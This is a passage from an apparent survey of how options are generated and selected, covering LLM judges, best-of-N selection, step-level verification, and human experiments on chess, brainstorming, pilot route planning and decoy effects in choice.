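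A judge with a different source of evidence can do much better than a vote. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a second copy of a small Qwen model to estimate how probable a piece of reasoning is, given the question and the answer it led to. The training favored reasoning from the generator's correct attempts over reasoning from its wrong ones. Korman then used this estimate to choose among 32 attempts, counting only pools that contained both right and wrong answers.

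On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, Korman's judge picked a correct answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote. It needed only about two draws to beat a vote among all 32. But Countdown doesn't need a learned judge, because anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. On GSM8K's word problems, which have no such check, the two methods were nearly tied, at 76.5% for the judge and 75.4% for the vote. The judge did better when correct answers were in the minority (38.3% against 19.3%), and the vote did better when they were in the majority (99.7% against 92.7%).

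Sometimes no judge can assess a whole answer, but parts of it are easy to check. A description of a medical scan, for instance, may make several separate claims. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) check the claims on which the candidates disagree, so that one check can count for some candidates and against others. In the ideal case, 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and six checks identify the right one. Checking whole candidates one at a time could take 63 checks.

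Experiments on four sets of medical image questions gave less uniform results. Checking claims corrected some wrong choices when the checks were reliable and separated the leading candidates, but it did not help everywhere. The candidate pool also seriously limited performance. With 16 candidates per question, coverage ranged from 61.5% to 82.1%, so no selector could have answered the remaining questions correctly, which made up between about a fifth and two-fifths of the total.

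### Selecting or solving

A judge that can pick the right answer may be able to produce it on its own. In that case the candidates add little, and the system uses extra computation to make the judge act as a generator. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, answered each question eight times. A second model then viewed frames from the video and picked an answer. It also answered the questions without seeing the candidates.

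The table shows results on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of 1,837 such questions. A majority vote among the eight candidates scored 58.9%, and a perfect selector would have scored 78.8%.

| Judge | Answering alone | Choosing with the candidates | Gain from the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | 19.3 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | 17.6 points |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 10.9 points |
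| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 7.9 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | 2.5 points |

The three weakest judges gained the most from the candidates, but a simple vote would have done better than any of them. Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest, also tended to choose whichever option came first. Only the two strongest judges beat the vote. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best case for combining a pool with a judge, since its choices were better than both its own answers and the vote.

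Even that result is uncertain. A judge sometimes named an option that was not among the candidates, and the usual scoring counts this as a successful selection if the option is correct. When the study counted only choices from the pool and corrected for multiple comparisons, the largest margin over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant.

On TempCompass, another of the benchmarks, Muse beat the vote by 7.9 points, 87.2% to 79.2%. Muse was 1.1 points more accurate without the candidates, so its advantage came from solving the questions, and the eight Qwen answers did not help. The margin over the vote, reported alone, could be mistaken for excellent selection.

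Selection by a judge beat the vote only when the judge was strong and the vote left enough room for improvement. No judge beat the vote where it already scored above about 87%, and on VRBench, where the vote scored 91%, both of the strongest judges did worse. Even these conditions were not sufficient, because on MLVU-Test the vote scored only 73% and neither strong judge clearly beat it. The 87% boundary is based on only two pools, one of which Muse had generated, so the loss of Muse's advantage there may be partly because it was choosing among its own model's answers.

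*Selecting or Solving?* recommends first measuring the accuracy of the vote and of the judge's unaided answers on some labelled questions. If the judge's choices do not beat the vote, it recommends dropping the selection step and using either the vote or the judge's unaided answers, whichever is more accurate. The size of the selection gap is not enough to decide this, because it did not predict where a judge would help.

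### Turning criticism into new candidates

A judge that can explain what is wrong with a candidate has another use. Tomihari and Ichikawa call their method Verify-Repair-Reselect. A single language model does all the work, in five steps:

1. Before seeing any candidates, it writes criteria for a correct answer. Some are requirements, and others only break near-ties.
2. It marks each candidate on each criterion as satisfied, violated or unknown, and has to cite evidence. It spends further checks where they could change the ranking, then compares the top two candidates in both orders to choose a winner.
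3. If at least one candidate scores well enough and few judgments are unknown, it returns the winner. Otherwise it goes on to repair.
4. It writes three new candidates: a repaired version of the winner, a repaired version of the runner-up, and a solution that takes a new approach.
5. It discards duplicates and unusable candidates, including programs that fail the public tests. It then chooses between the original winner and the remaining new candidates, using the same criteria.

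The method is no longer limited to the best of the original candidates. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B had produced five wrong programs for 117 of the 1,055 problems, and the method solved 18 of these. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 7 of 215 such problems.

The overall gains were small. Tomihari and Ichikawa compared the method with a good judge that chose from the original pool, using two models and eight benchmarks. The method did better in nine of the 16 settings, tied in four and did worse in three. The largest gain, Qwen's 4.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, amounts to eight questions. Tomihari and Ichikawa did not repeat the runs or test the differences for statistical significance.

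Judging remained a weakness even after the pool improved. Gemma solved 18 LiveCodeBench problems for which the original pool had no correct program, but failed 18 others for which it had one. The final score therefore only equalled the original pool's ceiling, though this was 1.33 points better than choosing within that pool. The comparison doesn't include a pool with three more ordinary draws, so some of the 18 successes may have come from extra tries rather than from the criticism.

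Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, measure the value of criticism separately from the value of a verdict. In their system, a judge accepts or rejects a solution and explains why, and the generator revises the solution until the judge accepts it or 20 rounds have passed. They first gave the system perfect verdicts and told the generator only that a rejected solution seemed incorrect. Adding criticism from an untrained Qwen3-8B judge raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points. Criticism from a trained judge added another 3.2 points. Since the verdicts were perfect throughout, these gains came from better candidates.

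The training method relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution at hand. One copy of the model sees the reference solution and criticizes an attempt. Another copy learns to give the same criticism without seeing the solution. The table compares the resulting system with larger Qwen models that answered once without a judge. Qwen3-8B solved each of the problems less than 20% of the time but at least once in 32 tries.

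| System | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the trained judge | 27.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, one answer | 17.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, one answer | – | 23.6% |

On problems it had failed in all 32 tries, the small generator also did better than Qwen3-32B, scoring 5.5% against 2.7% in mathematics. Revisions with an untrained judge brought no real benefit on the science problems, so most of the advantage there came from the judge's training rather than from extra chances to revise.

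This is strong evidence that a better judge can make up for a smaller generator, but the small model could write up to 21 solutions, with a round of criticism between each, while the models it was compared with wrote one. The judge had also learned from reference solutions to similar problems, so it added knowledge from outside the generator.

Better judging can also produce a better generator. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the judge's criticism. The model then solved 47.7% of the hard mathematics problems on its first attempt, before receiving any criticism, up from 36.7%. Continuing the ordinary training brought no gain.

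### Judging each step

The largest theoretical savings come from judging an answer while the generator is still writing it. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.5, given that the earlier steps are right. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million tries. With a perfect judge of single steps, the generator can redraw each wrong step and keep every correct one. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole solution takes about 40 draws.

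More generally, if each step is correct with probability α and a solution has L steps, a success takes an average of 1/α^L whole attempts, or L/α single-step draws. The table gives both for 20 steps.

| Chance that a step is correct | Whole attempts per success | Single-step draws with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 22 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 40 |
| 10% | 10²⁰ | 200 |

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) develop the theory for judges that have to learn which steps are correct. They treat the two kinds of error separately because the consequences differ so much. If the judge rejects a correct step, the generator can usually try again, but if the judge accepts a wrong step, all the later steps may depend on that mistake.

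Small false-accept rates add up over a long solution. In the example with 50% steps, suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted step is then correct about 95% of the time, but all 20 are correct only 34% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a false-accept rate of about 0.5%. Even the judge with the 5% rate is very useful if an exact check of the finished solution is available. The system would then need about three complete runs, or roughly 125 single-step draws, to find a correct solution. Without the judge, it would need about a million runs.

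Gains in practice have been much smaller. Park and colleagues' robot verifier, which evaluates single steps imperfectly, added about 6 to 12 points on simulated kitchen tasks.

Even with a perfect step judge, the generator must be able to produce the correct next step. Balcan and colleagues require the generator to produce a correct next step with probability at least α from any correct partial solution it reaches. If 19 of the 20 steps each have a 50% chance of being correct, but the other depends on an idea that appears once in a million draws, the expected number of draws is again about a million.

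"Correct" also has to mean more than logically valid. A generator could write true but useless statements forever, or take a valid step that leads to a dead end. The judge therefore has to recognize progress as well as errors, and doing that for an unsolved problem may be nearly as hard as solving it.

With several generators, each step requires only that at least one of them has a reasonable chance of continuing correctly, so a group may solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. If no acceptable step appears after a set number of tries, the system answers "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues bound how often this happens by a sum of terms. Most of these terms shrink as the judge learns, but training the judge does not reduce the term for the share of problems on which the generators fail to meet that requirement.

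## Experiments with people: where the options come from

A person making a decision usually has to both generate the options and judge them. Most experiments on decision making study only the judging, because the experimenter supplies the options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that people are rarely given their options in everyday life. Someone who has just missed a train, for example, has to think of ways to spend the time until the next one. Kalis and colleagues define an option as a mental representation of an action that the person might decide on. The action need not be possible, since someone may consider going to see a painting tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. Such an option makes the pool larger without improving the best action the person could actually take.

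### Taking the first idea

In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed that experienced people often do well to act on the first option they think of. They argued that experience makes options come to mind roughly in order of how well they fit the situation, so later ones tend to be worse. To test this, they gave athletes a realistic game situation, recorded the options in order, and compared the final choice with the first option. The athletes typically stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60% of the time. Strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions.

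This is consistent with the rule that extra candidates never lower the pool ceiling. Suppose someone has a first idea and then five more that are, on average, one standard deviation worse. If the quality of each idea is independent and normally distributed with the same spread, at least one of the five beats the first 55% of the time, so a perfect judge would gain from the extra ideas. But someone who picked at random among the six would do 0.83 standard deviations worse, on average, than someone who kept the first. Stopping early suits people whose first ideas are good and who can't reliably tell which of their later ideas are better. Skill may also explain part of the athletes' result, since a player who knows a situation well may both consider fewer options and choose better.

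Chess allows a closer test, because ratings measure players' skill and programs can evaluate moves. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022), 34 players saw four positions. Each player had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four more minutes to settle on a final move. Two grandmasters, with help from a chess program, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

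| Group | Chess rating | Moves considered | Average quality of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced players | under 2,000 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Experts | 2,000 to 2,399 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
| Masters | 2,400 or more | 3.58 | 3.75 |

The stronger players considered more moves, although the theory had predicted fewer, and the differences could be due to chance. The masters' first moves were better than their second and third, but the other two groups showed no such pattern. The extra four minutes raised the average quality of the moves from 3.05 to 3.36. This gain came from the two weaker groups, as the masters' moves were just as good after 15 seconds as after the extra time. With only ten masters and four positions, however, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they gained from the extra time (p = 0.07).

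In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 players, who were weaker on average. The players listed 2.2 moves on average and kept their first move in 37.3% of cases. Raab and colleagues read this as a sign that the players relied on their first ideas, but a random pick would keep the first move half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. First moves were rated slightly higher than later ones, but not significantly. Higher-rated players again listed more moves. The correlation between the number of moves listed and a player's rating in very fast online games ranged from 0.28 to 0.44 across the four positions.

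Raab and colleagues also conclude that quick choices were no worse than considered ones, but this seems inconsistent with their averages. Experts rated the players' moves 2.32 on average under time pressure and 2.93 without it. In the two positions that called for an immediate tactical blow, the averages were 2.22 and 3.11.

Many of the losses occurred before the players chose a move. They came up with the optimal move in 7% of cases under time pressure and in 13% with more time. Even if these cases never overlapped, the optimal move was missing from at least 80% of the pools.

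The chess results suggest that masters lose little by acting on their first idea, while weaker players do better if they keep thinking. The four minutes gave players time to find new moves, but also to work out their opponents' replies and so judge the moves they already had. Neither study separates the benefit of having more options from the benefit of judging them better.

### What brings an option to mind

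If experience puts good options first, some process has to find them without examining all the others. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people use two kinds of value in turn. Memory holds a rough estimate of how good each action has generally been, which brings a few candidates to mind with little effort. The person then works out how good each would be in the present situation. Someone planning dinner may think of steak because it has usually been a good choice, then reject it because tonight's guest is a vegetarian.

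A simulation shows why this division of labour can be efficient. An agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up an action's remembered value took no time, working out its present value took one unit, and performing it took 25. An agent that evaluated every action had time to perform the best one once, while an agent that relied on memory alone could act 41 times but chose worse actions. When the correlation between remembered and present value was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, agents earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 of the actions with the highest remembered values. The size of this advantage depends on how long evaluation and action take. When a decision is important and there are few possible actions, evaluating all of them becomes nearly as good.

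Morris and colleagues separated the two kinds of value in people by making one of them irrelevant. They randomly assigned each month between 1 and 12 points. Participants learned these values over 132 choices between pairs of months, earning money for the points they collected. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The instructions made clear that the old points no longer counted. Afterwards, participants listed every month that had come to mind.

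Participants were still more likely to think of months that had been worth more. In the models fitted to three versions of the experiment, the odds of thinking of a month were roughly 25–40% higher if it had been worth 12 points than if it had been worth one. Once a month had come to mind, its third letter determined whether the participant chose it, and its old points had no detectable effect.

The best answer is May. Participants who had learned that May was worth only four points were less likely to think of it than those who had learned that it was worth 11, although both groups would have recognized it as an excellent answer. The process misses options like this, which are usually poor but right in an unusual situation. This may help explain why the people Siebert and Keeney studied overlooked so many good alternatives.

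The effect in the months task was modest, and some details remain unsettled. The worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, perhaps because they stood out. In another experiment, half the participants learned to associate the months with losses instead of gains, and for them the learned values had no detectable effect on which months came to mind.

Morris and colleagues found a stronger result with a more natural task. They asked people what they would cook for themselves after dental surgery, when they had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for how much the person generally liked them, but only 49% scored above the midpoint for how well they suited the situation. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability.

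People could not easily reverse the process either. When asked which meal they would least like someone to cook for them, they often thought of meals they liked. They were more than six times as likely to do this as to think of a disliked meal when asked for the best one. The comparison could mislead if people know more meals they like than meals they dislike, so Morris and colleagues repeated it with months, where good and bad options were equally common. The results pointed the same way but were statistically significant in only one of two rounds of data collection.

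People can reach less obvious options by continuing past the first few. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* used language models to analyse lists of options that people wrote for real-world decisions. In three experiments, the first options tended to be similar to one another and high in value, while later ones were more varied and lower in value. Likewise, people who listed more options produced more varied sets with a lower average value. The measure of value is rough because it is based on how positive the wording is, and options that differ in meaning may not differ in quality. Still, if the best option is unlike the first few ideas, a person who stops early won't find it.

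### Groups that propose and select

Several people can bring different experiences to a problem, but how they work together affects both the pool and the judging. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) studied this for new products in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. With new products, a company would rather have one outstanding idea and 20 bad ones than 21 that are merely good. They say the quality of the selected ideas depends on four things: the average quality of the ideas, their number, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad. The first three set the pool ceiling, as in the formula for the expected best of N, and the fourth determines how close the group's choice comes to it.

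Earlier research on brainstorming had mostly counted ideas or measured their average quality. It had found that groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. One reason is that only one person in a group can speak at a time. People may also hold back ideas for fear of criticism, or leave the work to others.

Girotra and colleagues compared two ways of organizing groups of four. Their 44 participants were students on a product design course who had practised generating ideas, and everyone worked in both ways. A *team* spent 30 minutes together thinking of products that a manufacturer could sell to students. In a *hybrid* group, members worked alone for 10 minutes and ranked their own ideas, then worked together for 20. Both kinds of group then had five minutes to agree on their five best ideas.

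Two separate panels rated all 443 ideas on a scale from 1 to 10. A panel of 41 business students rated how valuable each product would be to a company, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy it. The table gives the adjusted averages from the 2009 manuscript of the paper.

| Measure | Team | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 11.8 | 28.5 |
| All ideas, business value | 4.52 | 4.79 |
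| All ideas, likelihood of purchase | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| Best five ideas generated, business value | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Best five ideas generated, likelihood of purchase | 5.30 | 6.20 |
| Ideas the participants selected, business value | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Ideas the participants selected, likelihood of purchase | 4.63 | 4.95 |

The hybrid arrangement produced more than twice as many ideas, and they were better on average. The study found no difference in the spread of quality, but its measure of spread mixes differences between ideas with disagreement between raters, so it could have missed a real difference.

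The number of ideas probably explains about half of the hybrid groups' 0.85-point lead in the business value of their best five ideas. In both arrangements, the gap between the average idea and the best five roughly fits a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With that spread, having 28 ideas instead of 12 raises the expected average of the best five by about 0.42 points. The hybrid groups' higher average quality adds another 0.27 points. Some of the lead may be luck, because the same ratings were used to pick the best five ideas and to score them, and a larger pool gives more chances for an idea to be overrated.

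Most of this advantage disappeared when the participants chose. For the selected ideas, the hybrid groups' lead in likelihood of purchase fell from 0.90 points to 0.32, and they had no lead in business value. However, these figures include 5,720 ratings of business value, more than twice as many as five ideas per session would supply, so the hybrid figures probably also cover ideas that members had ranked while alone. If so, they are weaker evidence about the groups' final choices than they appear to be in the table.

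The participants' rankings are clearer evidence of poor judgment. In the hybrid arrangement, their rankings correlated with those of the outside panels at 0.16 for business value and 0.18 for likelihood of purchase. In the team arrangement, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.10. Under the simple model of a noisy judge, selecting with a correlation of 0.17 achieves only about a sixth of the gain from perfect selection. Girotra and colleagues conclude that the hybrid arrangement improves judgment as well as generation, but the team correlations are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance. They also found that the rankings people made alone predicted the panels' ratings better than either kind of group ranking did.

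The experiment also casts doubt on a common argument for brainstorming, that people improve on one another's ideas. Three coders compared each idea with the one before it on three features, including the type of product and its main benefit, and counted how many they shared. Successive ideas shared an average of 2.41 features in teams and 2.20 in hybrid groups. The teams built on earlier ideas more, but this did not give them more or better ideas, and by one of the two quality measures it made their ideas slightly worse.

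These were student groups with half an hour and little shared history, so a design firm whose members have long worked together might do better. Still, people working separately can produce a wide range of options even on a narrow problem. In the larger chess experiment, the players together chose 11 to 19 different moves per position, although each had considered only two or three.

### When a computer proposes first

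In the early 1990s, an experiment with airline pilots tested what happens when a computer proposes options to an expert. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, asked 30 professional pilots to change a flight's route because of bad weather. All the pilots could see the same maps and forecasts, but ten used each of three versions of the planning system:

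1. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route from point to point on the map. The computer filled in details such as altitude, fuel and arrival time, but did not propose routes.
2. In the second version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them.
3. The automatic version offered both of these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem. This route avoided all predicted turbulence and rain.

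*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. It examines when computer suggestions improve or worsen a dispatcher's planning.

The pilots' first two cases show a drawback and a benefit of having the computer generate the options. In the first, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and the computer's route passed just north of it. Only two of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose that route, while six chose a northern route that stayed farther from the storm. Drawing a route made them look closely at the map, where they could see how near the shorter path came to the predicted storm. Several then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the pilots who got a route from the computer looked at it on the national map and decided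 it was fine. Both routes were reasonable, but the computer's proposal led pilots to explore fewer alternatives.

In the second case, the pilots could go north or south of a storm. The distances were similar, but the northern route had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the map of winds. Nearly all the pilots in the other two groups went north. Here the computer showed a better candidate to people who might not have found it.

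The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered storms. Smith and colleagues chose it because the computer's first suggested route was poor. That route went east, between two severe storms that could easily grow and merge. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it predicted no turbulence or rain along the way. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer proposed a much safer route to the west. One version of the system led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan.

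That ratio comes from only ten pilots per version, so the counts were at most eight against two and may have been four against one. If five of the 20 pilots were going to make the mistake whichever version they used, chance alone would put at least four of those five in a given group of ten about 15% of the time. The recordings of pilots thinking aloud are therefore important evidence, because they show how the mistake happened.

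In this case, the pilots with the automatic version explored both eastern and western routes more often than the other groups did. Several generated the western route themselves, by drawing it or by changing the limits, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They went back to the computer's suggestion and showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the forecast was around the eastern route. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer to go west.

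For these pilots, the better route was already in the pool, so the loss was a selection gap. Their test also favored the computer's route. The computer had chosen that route because the forecast showed no turbulence along it, so a check for predicted turbulence could never count against it. The route's real weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and neither the computer's choice nor the pilots' check allowed for that.

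This matters for designs that rely on a person to catch a computer's mistakes. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard for situations the designers did not foresee. In the third case, the pilots had the expertise to reject the eastern route, but seeing it first changed how they compared it with the alternatives. But in a fourth case, with a single storm and reasonable routes on both sides, the version of the system had no clear effect on the pilots' choices.

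Asking people to produce their own options first would avoid the influence of an early suggestion, but it would not remove the other problems. One pilot with the sketching version planned the Cheyenne flight one leg at a time, choosing the next point that seemed farthest from the storms. He arrived at the same poor eastern route without considering a western one. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

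## Experiments with people: decoys and other effects of the menu

An option that nobody picks can still change which of the other options people choose. Most research on this comes from marketing and uses products with two attributes, such as price and quality. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those attributes has no reason to pick the worse option, so adding it to the menu shouldn't change what they choose.

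Two rules make this idea precise. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, requires that the ratio between two options' choice probabilities stay the same whatever else is on the menu. *Regularity* is weaker. It requires only that adding an option z to a menu S never raises the probability that people choose an option x already on it:

P(x | S) ≥ P(x | S with z added).

Suppose two options each attract half of the choosers, and a third option is then added and attracts 10%. Under IIA the new split must be 45/45/10. A split of 50/40/10 breaks IIA but not regularity, and a split of 55/35/10 breaks both.

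### The attraction effect

In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce could still write that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, then found a simple way to break it. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each menu had two or three options, and each option had two attributes, as in this example:

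| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper than the competitor but not as good, so neither dominates the other. The target dominates the decoy because it has a better rating at the same price. The competitor does not dominate the decoy because it costs more. The *attraction effect* is a rise in the target's share after such a decoy is added.

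Students picked the decoys only 2% of the time. But in comparisons between groups with different menus, adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell by only 3 points, from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier choices.

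### What a decoy does to the selection gap

A decoy is worth less than its target, provided the target is better on an attribute that matters. Adding the decoy therefore doesn't change the best candidate in the pool, so the pool ceiling and the generation shortfall stay the same. The decoy can change only the selection gap, by changing how often people pick each option.

If a share s of people move from the competitor to the target, the expected value of the choice changes by

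s·(V(target) − V(competitor)),

and the expected selection gap changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose the competitor is worth 70 and the target 60, and people pick each of them half the time. The expected gap is 5 points. A decoy that moves 9% of people to the target widens the gap to 5.9. If the target is worth 70 and the competitor 60, the same decoy narrows the gap to 4.1. So the same shift in choices can be a loss or a gain.

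The loss may often be small. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that research on the attraction effect has studied only people who are close to indifferent between the target and the competitor. If they are nearly indifferent because the two options are about equally good, they lose little by switching. But people can also be nearly indifferent because they don't know the product. Someone who cannot tell a good pension plan from a bad one may be easily swayed even when one plan is much better than the other.

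*Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment by Eickhoff, one of the few in which judgments can be checked against a true value. Assessors judged the relevance of one relevant document and two irrelevant ones. When one irrelevant document was clearly worse than the other, assessors tended to overrate the relevance of the better irrelevant document. This error of judgment may not have led to a wrong choice, since the relevant document could still receive the highest rating.

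### Similar options and middle options

Adding an option that people do want usually takes share from the options most like it, which is called the *similarity effect*. In the standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the town adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, IIA implies that a third of commuters will choose each option. More plausibly, half will still drive and the bus passengers will split between red and blue. Huber and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak in which people chose among gambles. The ratios between choice probabilities changed, which violates IIA, but regularity held.

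In the attraction effect, by contrast, the decoy usually resembles the target and helps it. Huber and colleagues suggest that any new option both takes share for itself and shifts shares among the others. The shift is visible with a decoy because a decoy takes almost no share, whereas an attractive new option takes so much from similar options that the shift is hard to see.

In the *compromise effect*, a new option makes an existing one look like a middle course. In a 1992 experiment with Minolta cameras, people who could choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240 split evenly. When the menu also included an even better camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The $470 camera was not a decoy in the strict sense, because neither of the others dominated it and a fifth of the people chose it. Adding such a camera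 can raise the pool ceiling, because it may be the best one for the buyer.

### Why a decoy might work

In one family of explanations, a decoy changes how much weight people give each attribute. In the beer example, the decoy widens the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, so the competitor's 20-point advantage may look smaller. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, describe a related idea based on rates of exchange. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and a third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000. This comparison makes the second car look like good value.

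Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, offer another explanation, that people actively look for dominance because it makes a choice easier. Someone who can't decide between the two beers can at least say that the target is better than the decoy.

The same result can also come from comparing options two at a time. Suppose a person compares two options at random, keeps the winner, and compares it with the remaining one. The target and the competitor are equally likely to beat each other, the target always beats the decoy, and the decoy beats the competitor with probability q. If the first comparison involves the target, the target wins overall half the time. If the competitor and the decoy meet first, the target has a 50% chance against the competitor but is certain to beat the decoy. Averaging over the three possible first pairs, the target's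 share is

1/2 + q/6.

With q = 0.5, the target's share rises from 50% to about 58%, close to the average effect that Huber and colleagues found. With q = 0, it stays at 50%, because a decoy that loses to every other option never eliminates the competitor.

Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of wider ranges from the effect of dominance. The participants chose among gambles with real money at stake. Suppose the target is a 60% chance of £10 and the competitor a 40% chance of £18, so that the prizes differ by £8. The experiment's main types of decoy would then look like this:

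| Decoy | Range of prizes | Options that dominate it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% chance of £8 | £10 | target only |
| 45% chance of £2 | £16 | target only |
| 40% chance of £2 | £16 | target and competitor |

If wider ranges cause the effect, the second decoy should help the target more than the first, and the third should help it as much as the second. If dominance causes the effect, the third decoy should do nothing.

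The results supported neither explanation. The ordinary decoys produced an attraction effect about half as large as earlier studies had reported. Doubling the range did not strengthen the effect. This fits the 1982 results, in which moderate and extreme range-widening decoys both raised the target's share by 13 points. But the decoys that both gambles dominated moved people away from the target. Castillo concludes that widening an attribute's range makes people give it more weight, not less, which would work against the attraction effect. Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show, so a single mechanism may not describe everyone.

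In most of Castillo's menus, one gamble had an expected value of about £5.80 and the other about £7. A decoy that moves 10% of people to the worse gamble therefore costs an average of about 12 pence per choice in expected winnings.

### Numbers, pictures and real products

Frederick and colleagues doubted that the attraction effect matters much outside the laboratory, because most experiments described every attribute with a number. They ran 19 comparisons in which people tasted drinks or jelly beans, saw photographs of hotel rooms, or chose between familiar films. None produced a significant attraction effect. In several, the added option instead lowered the share of the option it resembled, which they call a *repulsion effect*. Adding half-strength grape Kool-Aid to a choice between grape and cherry lowered the share of regular grape from 53% to 39%, just short of statistical significance.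 Adding a spring water with an unappealing name significantly lowered the share of the water it resembled, from 70% to 52%.

Two further experiments kept the options fixed and changed only how people saw them. People chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, with the chance of winning shown either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. The decoy was similar to the gamble on the large prize, but worse.

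| Gambles | Chance of winning shown as | Risky gamble's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Number | 14% | 28% |
| First pair | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second pair | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Second pair | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy worked only when the gambles were presented with numbers. But the shares with the decoy present were almost the same in both formats. The formats differed when people had only two options, and the results leave open why the wheels made the risky gamble more popular in that case.

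Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, two of five that added pictures or words, and none of the 27 where people experienced or saw an attribute directly. They also failed to reproduce a result from the opening chapter of *Predictably Irrational*, in which a decoy raised an option's share from 32% to 84% in a class of business students.

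Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes and got only 11 reliable results. Their studies were large enough to have found it more often if it were as common as the literature suggested. But at the usual 5% standard, chance alone would produce no more than about five such results, so the effect probably was real in some of their settings. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions weakened it considerably.

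The original authors replied that the effect depends on certain conditions, which *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) summarizes. A decoy may fail if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, don't notice that one of those options dominates the decoy, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, similarly argued that other influences on a choice often matter more, and that it is unsurprising when studies fail to find the effect where those influences are stronger. He argued that properly designed studies often do find it, especially where price is an attribute.

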